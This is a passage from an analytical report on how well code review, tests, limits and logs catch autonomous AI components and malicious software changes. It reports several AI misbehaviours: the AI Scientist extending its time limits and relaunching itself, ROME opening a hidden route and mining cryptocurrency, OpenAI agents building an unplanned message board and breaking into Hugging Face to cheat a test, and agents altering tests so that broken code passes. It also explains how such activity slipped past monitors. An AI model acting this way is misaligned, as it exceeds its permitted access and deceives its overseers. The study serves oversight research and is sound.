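One person noticed the code and another rejected it. It's unclear whether the maintainer would have found the dropper unaided, and Reuters couldn't reach them. The case shows that noticing suspicious code isn't always enough, because the author may have a plausible explanation and a reviewer has to hold to a conclusion while others argue against it. In the xz Utils case, similar pressure from accounts that were probably fake helped the attacker gain a position of trust.

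The case also differs from the problem of autonomous components because the change was ordinary malware, even though an autonomous agent wrote it. Demir had an obvious reason to object once he understood the change. Cline's extra line, by contrast, was an ordinary instruction that installed an agent. Nobody has identified who wrote that line.

AISI says several cases were close calls in which the outcome depended on people being vigilant. Its own staff learned of the attempt from unusual network traffic on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and only then found the pull request.

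| Case | What the added part did | Review before release | Who found it | What gave it away | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Stole from bitcoin wallets | None known, apart from the attacker's | Users of another tool | A warning about an outdated function | 46 days |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Opened customers' networks to spies | Could not have helped, as the source code was clean | FireEye, one of the victims | An intrusion, with an unfamiliar phone on a staff account | More than 8 months |
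| xz Utils, 2024 | Would have let an attacker run commands | The attacker was a maintainer | An engineer testing performance | Slow logins | 34 days |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stole keys and spread itself | None | A software engineer, then security companies | Tampered releases and stolen keys posted in public | About a day |
| Cline, 2026 | Installed an AI agent | None | Automated monitoring and a security researcher | An unusual publisher and a missing record | 14 minutes |
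| myNetwork, 2026 | Would have installed malware | Yes, in a public pull request | A student, then the maintainer | Reading the code, then running it in isolation | Never released |

### What the records leave out

Review caught one in six of the hidden functions in the table, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often review works, because people compile incident records mainly from attacks that got through. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, for example, is part of an open-source software foundation's catalogue of supply-chain compromises. If a maintainer notices a suspicious pull request and closes it, the attempt doesn't normally appear in such a catalogue.

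We can't tell from known incidents what share of malicious changes reviewers stop without also counting the attempts. If 1,000 malicious changes reach reviewers and they stop 990, ten get through, and people might later discover five of those. If only 20 reach reviewers and they stop ten, ten still get through, and people might again discover five. Both cases leave five incidents on record, but review stops 99% of the changes in the first and 50% in the second.

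In the myNetwork case, Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker until the institute contacted him. If the agent had been working for a criminal rather than taking part in a government test, the case would have been one more closed pull request on a small project, and Reuters probably wouldn't have reported it. Nobody knows how many similar refusals there have been.

The records also omit the functions that nobody has found, which makes review look better than it is. The missing refusals have the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. The functions people did find may also be the clumsier ones. If event-stream's attacker hadn't called a deprecated function, or the xz Utils back door had been half a second faster, those two attacks might not be in the table. Incident records therefore can't provide a detection rate, and the experiments with planted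 flaws are a better source.

The records are more informative about how the code reached its users. In three of the five successful attacks (SolarWinds, Shai-Hulud and Cline), it entered after the point where reviewers would have read it. In the other two, the attacker had become a trusted maintainer. Selection affects this count too, since attacks that bypass review are more likely to end up on the list. Even so, the cases suggest that review also depends on whether components reach an independent reviewer, which the formula leaves implicit. Let *r* be the share of components that reach such a reviewer in the form in which they will later run, and let *p* be the detection rate among those components. The share that review stops is then *rpq*. With the earlier illustrative values of 0.7 for *p* and 0.5 for *q*, review stops 35% of components if all of them reach a reviewer and 28% if only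 80% do.

*r* may be close to 1 for code that a model has just written, because the operator receives the text directly and can read it before running anything. It is likely to be much lower for anything that code installs.

Likhith claims that most supply-chain attacks are found within a day of release, so StepSecurity offers customers a tool that makes them wait two days before adopting a new version. That delay would have helped against Cline's extra line, and probably against the first tampered packages of Shai-Hulud. It would not have helped against the other three attacks in the table, which took weeks or months to find. Those releases came from the right publisher through the usual channel, so there was nothing odd about them until they ran. Cline's bad release was the easiest of the five to read, but that had little to do with how quickly the monitoring system flagged it.

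Most of these discoveries depended on knowing what was normal. Freund knew roughly how long a login should take, and StepSecurity's system had a history of earlier Cline releases to check against. An operator who has just received a new program from a model has no such history. If the program contains a loop that repeatedly calls a language model, the resulting traffic and delay will be there from the first day, and the operator may assume they are normal.

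## Is an autonomous component easier to spot than an ordinary flaw?

Noticing that a program calls a language model is probably easier than noticing that it lacks a check on holiday days. Working out what the program will do with the model's answers is harder. A reviewer must do both to notice an autonomous component in the sense that matters for *p*, because one who thinks the model is there to write product descriptions has no reason to warn the operator.

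### What there is to see

Many ordinary flaws are omissions. Nothing in the holiday program looked wrong, because the problem was a missing check. An autonomous component, however, needs several parts that all leave traces in the code. It needs a way to reach a model, usually over the internet, and an access key, a secret string of characters that the company running the model uses to identify whom to bill. It also needs a prompt (the text that states the goal), a loop or timer to keep it going, and some means of acting, such as starting other programs. Veedrac's paperclip script had most of these parts in fewer than ten lines.

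Reviewers taught to look for calls to a model might spot them as readily as Chromium OS reviewers spotted functions known to be dangerous.

Security researchers already search for such traces. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, looked for malware with a language model built in. Each model provider's API keys follow a recognisable pattern, so the team searched for those patterns in files on VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious files. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that a search covering a year found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. The team also searched for prompts written into programs and used small language models to judge whether the prompts looked malicious.

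One of the finds was MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind. Its files contained both keys and prompts, according to eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory*. The user chooses a type of attack, and MalTerminal then requests the code for it from OpenAI's GPT-4. There is no evidence that anyone used it against a real victim, and according to The Hacker News (2025), it may have been a demonstration or a security testing tool.

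An operator with a new program has an easier search than SentinelLABS had. The operator has only one program to check and needs to know whether it calls a model, not whether its author was a criminal. A text search for the names of the main model providers takes seconds.

The keys may be less help. Programmers learn to load keys from outside their code, so a well-written component would reveal less than MalTerminal did. Somebody would still have to supply the key, and having to do so would warn an operator who never asked for a model. But if the program already uses a model for another purpose, the component can share its key. A component also needs no key if it uses a model on the same computer, as the demonstration ransomware PromptLock did in 2025.

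A reviewer who finds a model hasn't necessarily found an autonomous component, either. A person chose MalTerminal's attack and GPT-4 wrote the code for it, which is closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow. The harmful code wasn't in the file, because GPT-4 supplied it only when the program ran. But a reader could find the prompt, which asked for ransomware and was hard to misunderstand. A prompt like "Keep the website running" is much less suspicious, though it could give a model far more freedom.

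### Why the signs may mean little

Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes most of the 7,000 files as harmless leaks, presumably from developers who had accidentally left their keys in. Plenty of legitimate software now calls a model, and almost all software uses loops and the network.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs call a model, and ten of those contain an autonomous component nobody asked for. A search for model calls finds all ten, along with 290 programs that are fine, so the reviewer has to read an average of 30 programs for each component. If only 30 programs called a model, including the same ten, the average would be three. A model call therefore becomes a less useful sign as language models become more common, even if nobody tries to hide anything. A reviewer who has just approved 29 harmless model calls may also have stopped expecting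 to find anything, like the volunteers in the baggage experiment.

The parts of an autonomous component may also be in different files. For example, an online shop's program might have one file that sends text to a model and returns the answer, which the shop uses to reply to customers. Another file runs maintenance commands, a third starts jobs on a timer, and a settings file lists the jobs. An AI system asked to reduce failed orders adds a job that sends the day's errors to the model and passes the answer to the file that runs commands. The shop now has an autonomous component, but three of its four parts were already there, and reviewers had approved each of them for a good reason. The new part is only a few lines in one or two files, and a reviewer who sees only those lines would have to remember what the other files do to recognize the danger.

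Even an accurate name can make an autonomous component harder to spot. A "self-healing service" may be a rule that restarts a crashed program, or a loop that sends the error to a model and carries out whatever repair the model generates, including changes to the program itself. An "optimiser" may be a formula that puts delivery stops in order, or a program that changes prices, measures the sales and tries again. A reviewer can learn from either name what the component is for, but not how much it can do. This is a case of opacity, meaning that it is difficult to tell from a plan or program what it will do, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

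A reviewer can easily accept a description of code instead of reading the code, and at least one automated reviewer did. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment with ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began to put comments at the top of its code claiming that the puzzle needed various advanced skills, although the code was simple and had nothing to do with them. The labelling model copied the claims into its labels. The researchers solved the problem by removing the comments from the code they showed the labelling model.

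People may be harder to fool than that model was, but they would also benefit from reading the code before the description. This doesn't work for plans. If a plan says "set up an optimiser for the warehouse", there is no code to read, so the reviewer can only ask what the optimiser will be allowed to do.

### Three systems that did more than anyone asked

In three well-documented cases, AI systems did things nobody had requested. The developers had deliberately built these systems as agents, so nobody needed to discover that an agent was present. The cases still show who noticed the unrequested activity and whether anyone could have read about it in advance.

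Sakana AI, an AI company, developed The AI Scientist with two universities. The system generates ideas for machine learning experiments, edits and runs the code for them, and writes a paper about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run the system added an instruction for the experiment's script to restart itself, and the number of running processes grew out of control until a person stepped in. In another run, it saved its progress so often that it used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

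Dharna and colleagues reproduce two of these edits. One raises the time limit from two hours to four, and the other adds a command that relaunches the script. Anyone who read the edited scripts before they ran could have seen both. The developers told them that, at the current level of ability, such attempts are "easy to spot and patch". That is credible for edits as crude as these, but the developers had built the system, and in the case of the relaunch they had many runaway processes to explain. The system was also meant to work without anyone reading each script, and it produced hundreds of papers in a week.

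(The relaunching script was not an autonomous component in its own right, since it only started the same thing again. The two accounts also disagree about how well the developers had isolated the system. The 2024 paper says there was "minimal direct sandboxing", whereas the developers later described a controlled sandbox, an environment closed off from everything else.)

ROME, a language model trained on Alibaba's cloud servers, had no script that anyone could read beforehand. It was learning to use a computer by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded when they work. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the cloud firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

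The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the model was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the actions itself. It had opened a hidden route from an Alibaba server to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mining, though neither was part of its assigned tasks.

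Nobody could have found this by reviewing the training program, which let a model choose and run commands, as intended. The model generated the particular commands only moments before they ran. People could read them afterwards in the logs, but the team had no reason to look until the firewall issued an alert.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest of the three cases took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was training and testing agents in closed environments. To let them install software, it gave them access to Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. In May some agents began leaving notes for one another there, asking for files or information. Other agents found the notes and answered, creating a message board that nobody had planned. In July agents taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI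 models and datasets.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to agents using the message board and decide that the test can continue |
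| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
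| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the victim knew about the attack at least four days before the developer knew that its own agents had carried it out. Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and the combination of several alerts revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would normally have taken days.

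OpenAI staff first saw the message board in use 55 days before the company linked its agents to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff understood that agents were using the board to move through the network. Yet even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the board existed or that it mattered. Different people had noticed different parts of the activity, and nobody had put them together.

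The scale wasn't obvious either. An investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Their aim was fairly modest, as Hugging Face later concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test (quoted in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

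A reviewer who read the test's code beforehand would have found no message board in it. The agents built the first version using a shared password that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without needing a security hole. A careful reviewer might have asked why so many agents could write to the same place, but that is a question about access control, and Chromium OS reviewers usually missed access-control flaws.

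Pull request review can come too late, because many projects automatically test proposed changes before a person looks at them. On 13 July the agents opened a draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private codebases. Nobody merged it, so in that sense review worked, but the agents still got the project's automatic process to run code that sent a signal over the network.

In all three cases, the first alarm that led to an investigation seems to have come from something that happened while the system was running. A reviewer could have read only the AI Scientist's edits beforehand. For the other two systems, a reviewer could have established in advance that a model would choose commands and what those commands would be able to reach. That might have been enough to prompt tighter limits, but it would not have shown what the agents were going to do.

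### What no checking procedure can decide

Even a reviewer with perfect attention and unlimited time couldn't always tell whether a program contains an autonomous component. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property that some programs have and others don't, as long as it concerns what programs do and not how their text looks. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

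Behaving as an agent is a property of this sort. Suppose a checker could always recognise agents. We could then take any program and build a new one that runs it where it can't affect anything and starts a known agent if it stops. The new program would behave as an agent exactly when the original stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether any program stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

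The theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible program, and reviewers don't need one to tell that a nightly backup job isn't an agent. The theorem also doesn't show that hard cases are common in practice. When a program calls a language model, a more ordinary obstacle is that much of its behaviour depends on the model, which isn't in the code under review.

The theorem also applies only to a checker that has to answer yes or no. A reviewer can say "I can't tell" and refuse the program. If reviewers refused everything they couldn't establish to be safe, and never made a mistake in doing so, no autonomous component would pass, but they would also refuse some sound work.

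Suppose that ten of 1,000 programs contain an autonomous component. The reviewer recognises the component in six of these but can't understand the other four, or 200 of the 990 sound programs. If the reviewer rejects everything unclear, this stops the remaining four components but also 200 sound programs, or 50 for each component. These numbers are again invented, but the loss depends heavily on how many sound programs are hard to read. An operator can reduce it by sending unclear work back to be rewritten more simply, which takes little effort if a model does the writing.

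Another option is to make rules about something easier to check than behaviour. A tool can verify that a program's text never mentions a certain function, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out. An operator can also run the program without internet access, so that it can't reach a remote model whatever its code contains. But exceptions can defeat such a rule. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to keep agents off the internet, but it made an exception so that they could install packages, and the agents reached the internet through the package service.

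### Testing for an agent

When reviewers can't tell by reading whether a component is an agent, an experiment may settle it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions had different effects. The definition is meant to separate systems that act to bring about an outcome from things that merely happen to cause it. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

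Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise it is on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it heads left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, so that the probability of finding it on the right falls to 10%, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should head left. Heading left would also be better if the cheese were back on the right but the experimenters altered the ice so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time. A mouse that switches direction in both cases is evidently after the cheese, while one that always heads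 right might only be doing so out of habit.

The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish between a lasting change that a system can adapt to over repeated trials and a single intervention made after the system has settled on its policy. If somebody moves the cheese once without the mouse knowing, the mouse will go the wrong way, which is not evidence for or against its being an agent.

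The same approach could distinguish the two kinds of self-healing service. Normally, both restart a crashed website, and their records look identical. A reviewer could set up a copy of the website that restarting doesn't fix. The service with a fixed rule will keep restarting it, while the one that consults a model may respond to the failed restarts by trying something else, such as editing a file or installing another program.

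The experiment is unnecessary for the fixed rule, because anyone who reads the code can work out what it would do in the altered website. The other service's code shows only that the model will decide. Watching it in normal use doesn't help much either, because both services then do the same thing. The definition depends on what a system would do in circumstances that may never have arisen, so the reviewer has to change the circumstances and see what happens. Kenton and colleagues note that such experiments require few resources in software simulations, which helps anyone reviewing programs.

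Kenton and colleagues conclude from this test that a thermostat alone is not an agent, whereas Franklin and Graesser consider it a very simple one. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have designed it differently had they known about the cooler. Similarly, they count the process of training a system by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished system, because most such systems stop adapting once training ends.

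A language model inside a program has usually finished its training, which could mislead a reviewer, because a loop that shows the model the result of each action may still let it change course during a run. A reviewer would need to test the particular program to find out whether it does. A system that does not change course can still do damage. For example, a fixed policy that learned during training to open hidden routes out of a server may keep opening them afterwards.

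A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one. For example, an experiment on flatmap-stream would have shown nothing without the right bitcoin wallet. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from 2001 in which researchers let small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. The researchers tested each new variant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying still sped up, because the programs had evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it. Nobody designed this behaviour, but a planner could deliberately build it into a component to hide it.

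The test doesn't measure how much a component can do. The mouse passes, though it can only walk to one of two squares. An operator who has established that a self-healing service is an agent still has to find out which files it can change and which other programs it can start.

### What an experiment on reviewers would need

None of this evidence measures *p* for autonomous components either. SentinelLABS used automated searches, and there is no count of what people missed in the incidents at Alibaba and OpenAI.

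A direct experiment could largely follow the design of Braz and colleagues. Researchers would give one group of developers a short program, labelled as an agent, with an obvious loop around a language model. A second group would get a program that does the same things but is split across several files and named "self-healing service". A third would get a service of the same name that only restarts a crashed program. Half of each group would learn beforehand what an autonomous component is.

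The question the developers are asked would matter as much as the code. Asking for security flaws would be too narrow, and asking whether the program contained an agent would reveal what to look for. It might be better to ask them to list everything the program could do without further approval. Developers would count as having noticed the component if they answered that the program could run any command the model wrote, but not if they answered only that it calls a language model. The group with the harmless service would show how often people raise false alarms. Without that group, a reviewer who objects to every self-healing service would get a perfect score.

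## What happens when AI writes more code than people can read?

Developers in an experiment like that would have time to read the whole program. At work, AI systems now write code faster than people can read it, so some of it goes into use unread. The share of components that reach an independent reviewer, *r*, may be close to 1 when somebody reads the code a model has just written. *r* falls when code goes unread, and *p* may fall too if reviewers hurry through the code they do read.

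### Twice the code, half the comments

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (accepted into the code) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

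| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers who had time to comment on only three a month before the increase probably did not read all the extra ones closely, though a careful reader may also approve code without comment after finding nothing wrong.

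The percentages understate the change because they apply to a much larger total. By these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The number that received a human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but not nearly enough to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

The problem was the quantity of code, not that reviewers were more lenient when AI had written it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-generated drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

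Public projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median amount of code that regular contributors submitted nearly tripled. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, but wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines as before. Comments on AI-assisted pull requests fell a little further. Reviewers gave the least attention to 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, and the share of those changes with any human review fell from about 50% to below 30%.

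Fewer comments per line is weak evidence of less attention, because AI tools may write longer code with fewer small faults. Other studies of open-source projects have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person and an AI tool together closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. The faster merges may only be due to people giving the agents smaller tasks.

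Developers complain about the workload of reviewing AI-generated code. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. They found the posts by searching for "ai slop", so the sample illustrates the complaints but can't show how common they are. One team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. A reviewer described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another asked the people who submitted a change whether they knew what it did, and rejected it when they didn't.

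Some of these developers' colleagues will not review a pull request of 500 lines or more. This limit should help with ordinary mistakes, but it may make an autonomous component harder to recognise. The online shop's component needed only a few new lines, and a larger one could be split across several pull requests, each under the limit.

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. It reports that larger AI-written changes tend to get more superficial review, and that where review is shallow, defects introduced by AI persist longer and spread to more files and projects.

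The study's weak point is its method for identifying AI-written code. It used a detector tested on human code from 2008–2010 and code from recent language models, so the detector could have scored well by telling old code from new. It put AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, when the main coding assistant was new and ChatGPT didn't exist for most of the year, so it probably labels a good deal of human code as AI's. If so, the finding may be that defects last longer after shallow review, whoever wrote the code, which would be just as bad for an operator relying on review.

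### Why a flat revert rate proves little

He and colleagues also looked for signs that quality had suffered. Reverts, which undo a merged change, usually because it caused trouble, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. The share of pull requests that reviewers accepted drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same codebase.

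This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had approved large amounts of broken code, someone would have had to revert it. But it doesn't show that review still worked well, because the revert rate also depends on how many faults the authors make and how many of those faults people notice later.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes used to be faulty and reviewers caught half, which let ten through. Better models then cut the faulty changes to 13, while hurried reviewers catch only a quarter. About ten still get through. The revert rate hasn't moved, though review is half as effective as it was. (These numbers are invented. He and colleagues couldn't measure either quantity.)

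The acceptance rate is even less informative, because a company that starts approving changes automatically will accept many of them. He et al. add that developers may have given AI the safer changes, and that counting reverts leaves out incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

The revert rate might be useless for an autonomous component, because people revert a change when something breaks and they trace the cause to it. A self-healing service that consults a model may keep the website running better than a simple restart would, and nobody reverts a change that seems to help. The revert rate would have looked excellent during the 46 days before anyone recognised the hidden code in event-stream.

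### How long it would take to read Bun

Bun is a popular program for running and testing JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude models to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time produced the Rust version in 11 days, with Sumner supervising. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

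Assume that a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reading as much code as the Zig version contained, once, would take

535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours,

or 33 working weeks of 40 hours. The change that Sumner merged was larger than that, adding 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours, or 63 weeks. Over 11 eight-hour days, one person reading at this speed would get through 3.5% of it. To finish, they would have to read three lines a second.

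Even at four times the assumed speed, a reader would need nearly four months to read the merged change. A reviewer checking a translation would also have to read the original.

Sumner therefore relied on other checks. Bun already had a test suite, a set of small programs that check its behaviour, with more than a million checks on some systems. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects code with certain memory errors, and it reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds along the way. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every change. Sumner read a lot of the code next to the original, but spent much of his effort checking that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring problem, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

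By July, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. One came from a temporary value that a copy of Claude had left in place. The value cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. Although a comment beside it marked it as temporary, it got past the tests, the compiler and the AI reviewers.

Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only those people had found within two months. Sumner also has an interest in the project's success because it used his employer's model. But Prisma, a company that runs the new version for its own customers, found that it behaved better than the old one. Prisma adds that the translated code still needs review, and that the parts that don't yet follow normal Rust style need reworking.

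Translated code is unusually easy to check without people reading it, because the original shows what every part should do and any part without a counterpart is suspicious. If a copy of Claude had added a loop that called a model to decide what to do next, an AI reviewer could have objected simply because the original had no such loop. Most requests are for something new, so there is no original to compare the result with.

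### Many small chances

A reviewer who almost never lets a component through may still do so eventually if there are enough changes. Let *s* be the chance that any one change contains an autonomous component and gets it past review. If one change in 500 contained a component and review stopped half of them, *s* would be 0.001. Assume that the changes are independent, so that what happens with one makes no difference to the others. The chance that all *n* changes go by without a component getting through is then (1 − *s*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one gets through is

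1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Chance per change (*s*) | 100 changes | 1,000 changes | 5,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

Ten developers working at the earlier pace of the company that He and colleagues studied would submit about 210 pull requests a month. If *s*, the chance that a given pull request carries an autonomous component past review, is 0.001, the chance that at least one gets through in a month is 19%. At the later pace of about 440 pull requests a month, that chance rises to 36%. If hurried reading also doubled *s*, it would rise to 59%. Nobody has measured *s*, so only the direction of these changes is meaningful.

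The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same model may write every change and the same few people may review them. At the opposite extreme, either all 1,000 changes get a component through review or none do. The chance that any component gets through is then 0.1%, compared with 63% under independence, but if one gets through, all 1,000 do. The average number that get through is *n* × *s*, or one, in both cases. Real changes are probably somewhere in between. A model might avoid autonomous components in most projects and then add several to the one where they seem useful, and a reviewer who had accepted the first would have a reason to accept the rest.

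The formula also counts every component that ever gets through, including those that somebody later removes.

### Tests and AI reviewers

Tests are good at showing whether a program does what somebody asked for, but much worse at showing whether it does anything else. To test a self-healing service, a programmer might crash the website and check that it is working again within a minute. Both the simple restart rule and the loop that lets a model run any command pass this test. A test could distinguish them only if somebody had thought to forbid something, for example by making the test fail whenever the service edits a file.

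Tests also lose their value if the system that writes the code can change them. Some developers in Baltes and colleagues' collection complained that agents altered tests so that broken code would pass. One agent made up outside services and then wrote imitations of them for its tests to use. Sumner reports that none of Bun's tests were skipped or deleted, and says he checked for himself that they were running.

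AI reviewers have a great advantage over people because they can read all the code. In the Bun project, each reviewer saw only the code change, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. This should make a reviewer harder to mislead than the model that copied false claims from comments in the puzzle experiment. The reviewers caught real errors, including one that would have made Bun free the same memory twice.

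The same arrangement has a drawback when the danger is spread over several files, as it was in the online shop. An AI reviewer could look at the whole codebase instead, but only if somebody set it up to do so and asked it about more than bugs. Yang, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *CyberDual* that three AI reviewers caught 85–91% of planted flaws, which is better than most of the human results above, but they still missed 9–15%.

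If the author and the reviewer are copies of one model, they may also agree for bad reasons. Whatever led the first copy to propose an autonomous component could lead the second to consider it good engineering. A model from a different company might object, or it might have learned the same habits from similar code. An explicit rule that every call to a model needs a person's approval would not depend on whether the reviewer considers the component good engineering.

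Wang and colleagues suggest moving trust from the individual change to the whole process that produces it, with automated analysis and AI checkers working alongside people. Sumner worked roughly this way. Bodkin and colleagues object that automated review can't replace human understanding without proof that it is adequate. The disagreement may be smaller in practice, because Sumner understood the original program thoroughly before any model worked on it. An operator who asks for a new program and reads none of it has no such understanding.

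### Limits and logs

An operator can restrict a program without knowing what is in it. The operator might allow it to contact only a few named internet addresses, read only certain files, and install nothing new without a person's approval. These restrictions would also apply to an autonomous component that nobody noticed. Its chance of getting through review would still be 1 − *rpq*, but it could do less afterward.

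Whether a program has 500 lines or a million, a person can check a list of 12 permitted network addresses in a minute. If a component needs a model on the internet and the program has no other reason to use one, leaving model providers off the list will stop the component. A rule against unapproved installations would have stopped the extra line in Cline's package from installing OpenClaw, if the rule covered scripts that packages run automatically.

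A limit protects only against what it covers. Some of Bun's tests deliberately use up a computer's resources, so Sumner capped the memory and processor time they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Many programs also need the same permissions that would make a component dangerous. The shop already had permission to contact a model and run maintenance commands, so the new component could do both without any new permissions. OpenAI's agents got out through the one exception in their network restrictions.

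Somebody also has to check changes to the limits themselves. A request to add an address to the list usually arrives as an ordinary pull request, which a tired reviewer can approve without comment. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review. One sensible rule would be to always require human review for a change that gives a program new access, adds a dependency or calls a model in a new place. This would reserve reviewers' limited attention for a small share of the changes.

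Logs, the records a program keeps of what it does, can reveal a component that every other check missed. They include the commands the model chose, which the code doesn't. People discovered most of the supply-chain attacks above from how the software behaved, and Alibaba's team learned what its model had been doing by comparing logs.

But a log helps only after the component has started, and by then the component may have sent emails or deleted files. Someone also has to read the log, which gets harder as the amount of software grows. Hugging Face needed AI agents to go through the 17,000 events from a single intrusion. Keeping the log somewhere the program can't write to helps, as does alerting someone to particular events, such as the first time a program starts another program. Even then, people may see an alert and carry on, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

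### Sampling what people understand

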